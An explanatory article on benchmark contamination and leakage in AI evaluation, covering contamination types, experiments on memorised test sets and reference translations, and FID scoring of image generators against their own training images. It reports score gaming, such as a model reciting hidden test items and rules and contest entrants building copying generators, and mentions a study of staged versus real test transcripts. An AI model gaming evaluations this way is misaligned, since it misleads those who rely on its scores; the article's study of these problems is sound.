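# Leakage between the reference examples that score AI systems and the systems being scored

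## What does a score measured against reference examples assume?

Researchers score many AI systems by measuring how closely their output resembles examples that people already trust. They compare a machine translation with a professional's, a generated picture with photographs, or a chatbot's answer with an answer key. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, points out that people use such scores to rank systems, choose models and, increasingly, inform decisions about deployment. In each case, they assume that the score reflects an ability and not privileged access to the test.

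Leakage is any route by which information about the examples, or about the scoring rule, reaches the system and raises its score without improving the ability being tested. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, and leakage of those items, their answers or close variants of either is usually called benchmark contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts such cases into five types. It opens with two students who can't be told apart by their exam scores. Both got 92%, but one reasoned through every question and the other had seen the answer key.

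### The parts of an evaluation

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation for machine translation that also works for most other tasks. The system under test, h, takes an input x and returns an output h(x). The evaluator has a reference r, an example of good output, and applies a metric M, a rule that computes a number from the input, the output and the reference. The score on one item is M(x, h(x), r), and a benchmark score is usually the average over many items.

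Suppose a restaurant wants its Spanish menu translated into English. The Spanish menu is x, the translation program is h, the program's translation is h(x), and a professional translator's version is r. If the program can search the web while it works, h includes both the program and its search tool.

A reference-based metric compares h(x) with r. For the menu, it might count how many words and phrases the program's version shares with the translator's, which is roughly how the metric BLEU works. But "grilled squid" and "squid from the grill" are both acceptable, and only one can match the translator's wording. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that many tasks need several references for this reason, and that people must write and check each one.

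A reference-free metric scores an output without a reference example. For instance, someone who knows no English could check that every price on a Spanish menu appears in the English translation. Some published metrics run a similar check on names and other key terms.

A learned metric contains a trained model. People score thousands of translations, a neural network learns to predict their scores, and the network then scores the menu. Learned metrics may or may not use references. COMET-QE, one of those Ito and colleagues describe, predicts human scores from only the source text and the translation. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, is also a learned metric.

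A reference can be any example that a score depends on comparison with, even if it isn't a correct answer. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators, compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, so no generated image has a particular real image to match. In their safety-testing paper *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an LLM judge pairs of transcripts, one from a staged test and one from real use, and counted how often it mistook the staged one for the real one. The real transcripts are the references in this case.

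### The independence assumption

For a score to mean what people take it to mean, r and M may influence the output only through the ability under test.

The condition needs some care, since h(x) and r are supposed to resemble each other. A good program and a good translator produce similar English because both worked from the same Spanish menu, and the metric exists to pick up that resemblance. The trouble starts with a path that bypasses the menu, for instance when the program's training data included this translator's version. Imagine that the restaurant commissions a second translation from an equally good translator. Over many menus, an honest program will match both translators about equally well, while a program that has seen the first translator's work will match that one better. (For questions with a single correct answer the swap changes nothing, and the evaluator needs new questions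 instead.)

The words "only through the ability" allow ordinary engineering. A developer may learn from a poor score that the program gets prices wrong, and fix how it handles them. The metric has then influenced the output, but the program will also get the next restaurant's prices right.

The assumption comes from the statistical practice of splitting data into one part for training and a held-out part for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this works because the predictor is independent of the held-out data, so its accuracy there is a valid estimate of its accuracy in general, and a confidence interval can be calculated for it. They add that practitioners rarely use a held-out set only once. If someone tests many predictors on it and keeps the best, the chosen predictor is no longer independent of the test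 data.

Pombal and colleagues formalize the corresponding failure on the metric's side. If a metric M′, either M or a related metric, helped shape the output, the score becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r) and partly measures the metric's own influence.

A breach of independence does not by itself inflate a score, because a model may have been trained on a test item and still answer it no better. Angulo and colleagues hold that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the claimed capability. Singh distinguishes more sharply between whether a system encountered a test item, which is a fact about its history, and the exposure effect, which must be measured as the difference in score between a system that had access and a matched one that did not.

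### What can leak

Reference items are the most obvious thing to leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case involving ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave it one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It produced the next four problems of the test in order, each with the reference solution, and even reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". None of this text was in the prompt, so a correct solution to those problems is no evidence of programming skill.

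Patterns shared by the references can leak even if no single item does. If 70% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "no", a system that has learned this can score 70% by always answering "no". When the metric rewards resemblance to the references, a system can also raise its score by learning their house style and typical length. Deeper patterns can leak too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Olmo 3, on half the items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, or on reworded equivalents of them, adding worked reasoning from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half that the model had never seen. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items hardly changed accuracy.

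The remaining thing that can leak is what the metric rewards, and this can happen without a reference. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition where systems answer questions from supplied documents, describes an example. One of the organisers' metrics measured faithfulness to the documents without using a reference, so entrants could score their answers before submitting them and, for each question, keep whichever model's answer scored highest. The team could not say whether this improved the answers or only their scores. The problem is close to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

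When a program does the grading, its rules determine what scores well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and specified no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Choral ranges are textbook knowledge, so this case could be a lucky guess. But the model also stated what appeared to be hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, and guessing is a less plausible explanation for that difference.

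Any of this material can leak by several routes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, takes three from earlier literature: samples from a common source that appear in both the training and the test data, test samples that nearly duplicate training samples, and repeated queries to the evaluator. Repeated queries reveal information even when the evaluator never releases the test data.

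### Where learning ends and copying begins

Every useful system has learned from examples that resemble the test, and this is generally accepted. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) labels training on a benchmark's own training portion "not contamination" and training on its test portion "cheating". *LiveBench* (2024), which describes a benchmark built to limit contamination, applies the same rule to mathematics contests. It treats the 2024 edition of an American school competition as a fair test for a model that trained on the 2023 edition.

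A score on a sample of test items is used to estimate how a system would perform on all the items the evaluator might have drawn. What the system learns from other samples of the same kind should help it equally on drawn and undrawn items, so the sample still represents the whole, but copied answers help only on the drawn items. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that build machine-learning models. It defines leakage as access to information about the task that "would not be available when solving a genuinely new task". Gathering experience over a series of tasks does not in itself count as leakage, since human practitioners do the same. In both cases, evaluators can check whether the gain persists on new items.

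Practice with a type of test can make this check less reliable. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With equal training computation, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, none of it meant to reveal the test items, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. They also converted two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, to MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had shown no clear lead on these tests before, but now led by 12 and 11 points. Since only the format had changed, practice with the format explains the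 leads better than memory of the questions does.

A test on fresh items would presumably not flag these newer models, because their advantage would carry over to new multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that such training "is not a malpractice". But it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that the newer models got more knowledge or reasoning out of the same amount of computation.

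Whether the same training history counts as legitimate preparation or leakage can depend on the claim attached to the score, because the fresh items must come from the population that the claim is about. New multiple-choice questions are enough to test the claim that a model answers multiple-choice questions well, since practice with the format is part of that skill. Testing whether the model knows more also requires questions in other formats, where much of the gain may vanish. Similarly, the MuSR gain carried over to unseen MuSR items but not to a related detective-story benchmark, although Olmo 3 scored so close to chance on that benchmark that the lack of improvement there is weak evidence.

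### How a small leak changes a ranking

Some invented figures show how little it takes. Let p be the fraction of test items that leaked, s1 the system's score on those items and s0 its score on the rest. The reported score is the weighted average

S = (1 − p)·s0 + p·s1.

If 100 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, the leaked fraction p is 0.10. A system that correctly answers 60% of the clean questions and 95% of the leaked ones gets 540 + 95 = 635 right, for a reported score of 0.635. A rival with no access to any of the questions scores 0.62 and ranks second, even though it is the better system.

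If the leaked questions are no easier than the others, the system would have scored 0.60 without the leak, and the inflation is p·(s1 − s0), here 0.035. As few as 58 leaked questions out of 1,000 would have lifted the system past 0.62 and changed the order. If s1 equals s0, the inflation is zero however many questions leaked, which illustrates Singh's distinction between exposure and its effect.

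*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a study of models whose training data postdate the events they are asked to predict, assumes that on a leaked problem the model reproduces a memorised solution with probability w and otherwise attempts the problem without it. In the notation used here, s1 = (1 − w)·s0 + w. The invented system's 0.95 then corresponds to w = 0.875, and the inflation becomes p·w·(1 − s0). The factor (1 − s0) affects rankings because a memorised answer raises the score only where the system would otherwise have failed. Weaker systems therefore gain more from the same leak and the same rate of memorisation. The system that would score 0.60 without leakage gains three and a half points, while one that would score 0.90 gains less than one.

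Real leaks can be much larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared four models on 20 benchmarks, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first with an average of 85.17. The researchers then gave each model no credit for test items it had recited in full. ERNIE fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four, while the others scored between 75.03 and 78.55.

Giving leaked items zero credit overcorrects, because it also takes away answers that the system would have got right unaided. It would put the invented system at 0.54, well below the 0.60 it would score without leakage. So even if the researchers caught every leaked item, ERNIE's average without leakage could be anywhere between 68.55 and 85.17. Its lead depends on items that it can recite, but the figures do not establish that it is the weakest of the four.

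## How much does training on the test answers or references raise a score?

To measure how much leakage raised ERNIE's average, a researcher would need an otherwise identical model that never saw the leaked items, and outsiders cannot train one. Comparing older models with newer ones is a poor substitute. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried this with public results, counting a model as clean if its training data ended before the benchmark came out. Most benchmarks had no clean models. It found a stable effect only for a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, where clean and possibly exposed models overlapped in ability. It concluded that contamination inflates scores but rarely changes the order of models, which might be expected if most of them have seen the same public tests.

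Other researchers deliberately train their own models on test material and compare their scores with those of clean models. The measured gains range from zero to more than 60 percentage points. The gain depends largely on what leaked, how often it appeared in training and what the model was trained on afterwards.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it. They separate information the system gets during training from information it gets during the test. They then divide the training information by whether it concerns the test item, the material behind the item, the event that settles the answer, or the general pattern that the items follow.

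| Type | What reaches the system | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item or its answer, in any wording | A web crawl collects a public benchmark | Keeping the items out of the training data |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | A private genomics test draws on published case reports, which the crawl also contains | Checking where the items come from, or writing items that combine several sources |
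| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the system to predict | A question asks which gene causes a disease, and the training data include the gene's later discovery | Asking about things still unknown when the training data ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | A model solves new word problems but fails when someone changes the names or numbers | Varying the items without changing the skill they test |
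| Acquired | The answer, while the test is running | An AI agent searches the web and finds the benchmark with its answers | Isolating the system and reading its logs |

A private test set keeps the test items themselves out of the training data, but it doesn't help with the genomics case reports, which were public before anyone wrote the test. Checking the sources doesn't help with the gene question either, because the sources may all predate the discovery while the training data extend past it. A question written after the training data ended can still follow a familiar template. No control on training data stops a system from looking up the answer during the test.

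Angulo and colleagues classify exposure to a test item as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Paraphrases and translations of test items therefore count as direct exposure, even though software that searches for matching text will usually miss them.

### A test that no model could pass by ability

In most experiments, it is hard to separate what a model recalled from what it worked out. Singh avoided this problem in LeakScale by inventing tasks that can't be solved by reasoning. Each task gives the model an arbitrary key and four possible values, and asks which value a private registry assigns to that key. In a Python task, the values might be 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the right one completes a program that filters records by a threshold. Software inserts the model's choice into the program and runs it on hidden data. Singh kept only the tasks in which one value gave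 the right output on every hidden dataset and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of them. A model that has never seen the registry can only guess, so it should score about 25%.

Singh built 1,024 tasks in Python and 1,024 in SQL, a language for querying databases, and divided each group in half. He then trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour and leave its original weights untouched. Adapter A trained on the registry entries for one half of the tasks, and adapter B on the entries for the other half. The rest of their training data was the same. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its entry and one that had not. The estimated effect is the average difference between them,

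τ = (1/N) · Σ (accuracy of the exposed adapter on task f − accuracy of the unexposed adapter on task f),

where N is 1,024 and each accuracy is the share of correct answers in 16 attempts. Since both sides of each difference concern the same task, an easy batch of leaked tasks cannot produce a gain. Any general effect of the extra training should also cancel out, because both adapters had the same amount.

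| Model and tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Adapter strength | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 0.28 | 0.7 |

All four gains are clearly above zero, but their sizes are harder to interpret because they depend on settings that Singh chose. He scaled the adapters down to less than half strength, and the two strongest adapters produced the two largest gains. He also ran one of the four combinations at a much higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its output. The table is therefore poor evidence that Gemma is more susceptible than Mistral on SQL, or less susceptible on Python.

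The chance-level baseline also left more room for a gain. When every item has leaked, the formula for memorised answers, p·w·(1 − s0), reduces to w·(1 − s0), so the four gains correspond to recall rates (w) of 4% to 14%, even though each adapter saw each of its registry entries 64 times. On a real test where a model already scores 80%, a recall rate of 14% would add less than 3 points. But real answers may be easier to retain than arbitrary registry entries, because they fit with other things the model has learned. LeakScale shows that exposure can cause a gain but gives little idea of how large the gain would be on an ordinary benchmark.

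The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points) and when he renamed their tables and fields (2.80 to 5.60 points). This is weaker evidence than it looks because all versions of a task carried the same key, which ordinary exam questions don't have. A model that had linked the key to its value could ignore the rest of the wording.

### How many copies does it take?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests in which a model must write out a full solution. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition math problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

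The models learned no mathematics from this. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero at every dose they checked.

Accuracy also fails to show the effect of smaller amounts of test data in training. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which falls as a model gives the correct text more probability. They fitted the usual scaling law, L = E + C₀·C^(−α), where C is the computation used for training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data they estimated E at 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a loss below that. If the extrapolation holds, a single copy lowered the loss more than unlimited training on clean text could, although it barely raised the score.

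Scores on multiple-choice tests are much easier to inflate. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Their largest model scored 52.1% on questions that were not in its training data, 67.6% on those included 4 times, 82.3% on those included 12 times and 95.4% on those included 144 times.

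The difference probably comes from how much the model has to reproduce. It only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others to pick it, but to recite a solution it must produce hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) that match the memorised text. If each token has a 99% chance of matching, the model will reproduce 100 tokens correctly 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time.

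Real models do somewhat better than this because the rest of a solution becomes more predictable as they write more of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows E + A·t^(−α), with constants that depend on the model and the number of copies. The probability of reciting all T tokens is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is clearly above zero, that probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the solution. If E is close to zero, the outcome depends on α. When α is at most 1, the probability shrinks more slowly but still tends to zero. When α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, and a model can recite a solution of almost any length.

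Temperature has a large effect for the same reason. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, so it keeps following the memorised solution. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model, after 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues call sampling at high temperature a "truth serum". However, their models had almost no real mathematical ability, so the experiment doesn't show how well this method would separate memory from skill in a model that has both.

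The effect of a leak also depends on later training. After the main training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's own training problems, which is legitimate. This lowered the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models had learned something from the fine-tuning, since their loss on altered problems mostly fell. But they had also forgotten some of the memorised solutions, which raised their test loss by more than the new learning lowered it. A drop in test score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that a model has forgotten some leaked answers.

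### Reworded and equivalent questions

In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording the questions removed the whole gain, but larger models behave differently. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model paraphrase every question in several benchmarks. In one problem from the GSM8K mathematics test, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer stayed the same.

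The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the paraphrases and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. A related coding model went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. These gains are close to the most that deliberate cheating could achieve, because the models trained directly on the whole test, 16 times over for MMLU. Test questions leaked by accident through a web crawl would make up a much smaller share of the training data.

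A 13-billion-parameter model already handles paraphrase well, which is probably why it could connect the two versions of a question. The models that failed were smaller by a factor of almost 40 or more. *CleanScore* (2026) suggests that this transfer also makes the effect of training on test questions harder to measure. In its experiments with planted questions, comparing scores on the original and reworded versions missed between about half and all of the effect, because the gain had spread to the reworded versions.

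Training data can contain equivalents of test questions even if nobody has paraphrased the test. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written one. Spiesberger and colleagues call it soft contamination when a model trains on an item that is worded differently from a test item but teaches the model how to solve it. They searched all of the training data from Olmo 3's later stages and a 1% sample from the earlier ones, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. Angulo and colleagues class this as distributional contamination. Keeping MBPP private would not have prevented this kind of overlap, because programmers would still have written functions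 that flatten lists.

Unseen items had gained as much as seen ones on MuSR, but results on other benchmarks were more mixed. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, accuracy rose by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. Training on problems equivalent to those in one half raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 points on the other. It also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, and at least part of that gain looks like ordinary learning.

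On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on equivalent puzzles barely raised accuracy, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost 9 points. The researchers suspect that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions differed too much from the real test. These results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of the test set word for word.

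To test a realistic level of contamination, the researchers first estimated how often equivalents of test items appear in training data. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem were true equivalents, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included MuSR equivalents at that rate, and compared them with models fine-tuned on a clean set of the same size. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher on unseen MuSR items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

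I would treat the word "realistic" with some caution here.

The rate comes from MBPP, whose short exercises are common in collections of code, whereas the researchers found no natural equivalents of MuSR items in the data they searched. Olmo 3's lead also came partly from a decline in the clean model, whose score on the unseen items fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth training passes.

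### When reference translations leak

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) report a suspicious result in *Towards Multiple References Era*. They fine-tuned BLOOMz, an open language model, to translate from Japanese to Chinese, and tested it on Flores, a widely used set of translated sentences. It scored 34.46 on a version of BLEU, the word-overlap metric, against 27.05 for their own dedicated translation system and 22.94 for GPT-3.5. On BLEURT, a learned metric that depends less on exact wording, all three scored within about a point of each other. Earlier work had reported that BLOOMz had been exposed to Flores.

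The researchers fine-tuned their own translation system on the test set to see whether a leak could produce this pattern. Its BLEU score rose by 8.81 points. They then had GPT-3.5 write additional references and scored the original and fine-tuned versions again. The gap between them shrank to 0.32 points, and BLOOMz dropped from first to last among the systems not deliberately trained on the test set.

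With extra references, a copied translation no longer has an advantage over a good translation in different words when the metric measures word overlap. Extra references helped less with BLEURT, where the gap fell only from 2.52 to 1.32 points. The researchers suggest that BLEURT rewards closeness in meaning and so cannot penalise a translation for sticking to one reference. Their scoring rule may also have contributed, because for BLEURT they kept only the score for the best-matching reference, so adding references could never lower the score of a copied translation.

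GPT-3.5 wrote the new references and was also one of the systems being tested. On them, it moved from 4 points behind the dedicated system to almost level, and some of that change may be because the references match its own style.

Zeng and colleagues could not rule out that fine-tuning on good translations had made their system a better translator. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a more careful experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, after removing test examples that already overlapped with the training data. They then continued training from saved copies of these models, mixing in sentences from the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation competition. The 2024 test set served as a clean comparison. If the leaked sentences had only taught the models to translate, scores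 on both sets would have risen together.

Training on source sentences paired with their reference translations raised BLEU by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. The average gain on the leaked set exceeded the gain on the clean set by up to 26 points. MetricX, a learned metric, showed the same general pattern. Leaking only the source sentences or only the references had small and inconsistent effects, so a reference helps a model little unless the model can connect it to its source sentence. But models trained on both as separate texts still gained more than models trained on the references alone.

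On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one, but size may not be the whole explanation. Both models trained on the same amount of text, about 325 tokens per parameter for the smaller and 41 for the larger, and Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably too much for the smaller one. Bordt and colleagues also found that larger models gained more when the amount of training text was fixed. But more clean text shrank the gain, and when they increased the text in proportion to model size, the pattern was no longer clear. The safest conclusion is that a large model gains more from a leak than a small one trained on the same data.

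### When exposure leaves a score unchanged

Leaked test examples may not help a model that lacks the background to use them. Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately kept Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training data, except for leaked test translations from those languages. Even 100 copies of the translations produced no meaningful gain, and BLEU stayed below 2. Among languages the models did know, however, the gains were larger when translating out of English, where the models had been weaker. A leak seems to help most when a model has some grasp of the task but plenty of room to improve.

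Exposure can also coincide with a lower score. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recommender systems built on a language model. They trained the model on a tenth of the target dataset mixed with six times as much data from unrelated sources, then tested seven recommendation methods on both films and books. Accuracy rose in 6 of the 14 cases, by up to 7.0%, and fell in the other 8, by up to 12.5%. One method's accuracy rose by 6.0% on films and fell by 9.1% on books.

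These results don't show that seeing the target data did harm. Zhang and colleagues compared the contaminated model with one that had received no extra training, so the figures combine the benefit of the leak with any damage from the unrelated data. Singh's paired adapters avoid this problem.

When the score gain from training on test questions disappears, the most common reason may be that the model forgets them. Bordt and colleagues showed a model with 124 million parameters some benchmark questions up to 144 times early in training, then continued training on clean text. After five times the "Chinchilla" amount of further training, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on those questions than on new ones. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four exposures raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after another 25,000 training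 steps.

Many current models train on well over five times the Chinchilla amount of data, so Bordt and colleagues argue that a few stray copies of a test often won't matter. They estimate from Llama 3 405B's training settings, for example, that it has forgotten the data it trained on at the start.

This is less reassuring for repeated or late exposure than for early exposure. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies spread throughout training had a stronger effect than copies concentrated at one point, and randomly mixing the training data spreads copies throughout. When a leak happens during fine-tuning, little or no later training follows to weaken its effect. The ZebraLogic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data were in the set used for reinforcement learning, one of the last stages before release.

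## What happens when a generator is scored against its own training images?

In the cases so far, test material reached a system by accident or because researchers planted it there. Image generators, however, are usually scored by comparing their output with the photographs they trained on, so leakage of the whole reference set is built into the test.

### How the Fréchet Inception Distance works

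The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. An evaluator runs each real and generated image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. Images with similar content tend to have similar features.

The evaluator then summarises each set of images by the mean of its features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With 1 for the real images and 2 for the generated ones,

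FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose this one feature measures furriness, and eight training photographs have the values 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2. Four invented sets of images would score as follows.

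| Images being scored | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of an honest generator | 6 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| New real photographs | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 |
| Copies of the training photographs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Four images with the value 3 and four with the value 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The copies score better than the new photographs, although no generated image could be more realistic than a real photograph. The last set also gets a perfect score, without copying any images, because FID depends only on the means and covariances of the image features.

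*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice of computing the real images' mean and covariance once, from the training set, and comparing them with those of tens of thousands of generated images. Researchers usually generate 50,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One advantage of the training set is its size, since reliably estimating a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 images.

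### A perfect score for copying

Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, imagine a model called "copycat" that only outputs its training images. They consider this model useless, yet it gets a perfect FID of 0 under the standard procedure.

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Replaying the training set scored 0.51 (lower is better), while a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to fool a second network that tries to spot its images, scored 38.6. On a small-format version of ImageNet, 1,024 memorised photographs were enough to beat a well-trained GAN. Today's generators score far better, so beating them would take more memorised photographs.

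The same paper gives a general reason why such metrics miss copying. Suppose a metric needs only m images to give a reliable value. A generator that has memorised m² good images and picks among them at random will seldom repeat itself in m draws. Its sample will look much like one from a generator with unlimited variety, so the two will score about the same.

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. With the smallest training sets, the models produced almost nothing but copies. FID improved as the training sets grew, because more copies covered more of ImageNet's variety. When the sets became just large enough for the models to stop copying, FID got worse because the new images were blurred. It improved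 again with still more data. Around that transition, someone choosing a model by FID could unintentionally pick one that copies.

### The dog-picture competition

In *On Training Sample Memorization*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a competition they ran that gave people a financial reason to lower their FID. Entrants on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, had to generate pictures of dogs. The training set contained 20,579 dog photographs from ImageNet. Each entry had nine hours on one graphics processor, with no internet access, to produce 10,000 images. In two months, 924 teams submitted more than 11,000 entries, and the top five won $2,000 each.

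The organisers expected copying and built a penalty into the score. They measured the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image in a network's feature space, then averaged these distances over the entry. If the average fell below a threshold, they divided the entry's FID by roughly that average, so an average of 0.1 made the score about ten times worse. Entrants could see a public score based on the Inception network. The final ranking used a different network, NASNet, and added dog photographs from outside the training set.

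The organisers then read the code of the 1,000 best entries. Some entrants had cropped, blended or added noise to training photographs. Others had trained a network to turn each of a list of codes into a particular photograph, or had passed the photographs through a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The most elaborate method was a GAN built to memorise. Its second network first learned to recognise the training photographs, and the generator then learned to produce images that this network would accept. The organisers banned this method after a long debate. The penalty had separated most copied entries from legitimate ones, which cut the reviewing time to about a fifth. It also penalised some legitimate entries and missed some copied ones, and the organisers corrected these mistakes by reading code and hearing appeals.

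Among 500 entries that passed the review, FID and distance from the training images had a correlation above 0.95 under both networks, so entries with better scores produced images closer to the training photographs. Bai and colleagues conclude that unintentional memorisation is "a serious and common issue".

The correlation between FID and distance to the training images doesn't by itself establish copying, because a generator that gets better at drawing dogs will produce images closer to photographs of dogs, including those in its training set. Bai and colleagues accept that some correlation is natural but point out that it remained high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. However, they measured both FID and distance in the same feature space, so any flaw that shifts an image's features could worsen both. To separate copying from quality, they would also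 have needed to know how close new photographs of dogs come to the training set.

### Using new photographs as a yardstick

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) presents a test that uses the training images, a held-out set of real images and a set of generated images. The test measures the distance from each held-out and each generated image to the nearest training image. It then compares every generated image with every held-out one and counts the pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set. If the generator has learned the true distribution, this should be true of about half the pairs.

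With n held-out and m generated images, the count U has an expected value of mn/2, and the test statistic is

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

With 100 generated images and 100 new real images, there are 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is farther from the training set in only 3,000 of them, Z is −2,000/409, or about −4.9. Chance would almost never produce a value that low, so the generated images are closer to the training set than new real images are. A value far above zero indicates underfitting, in which the generator's output is too far from real images.

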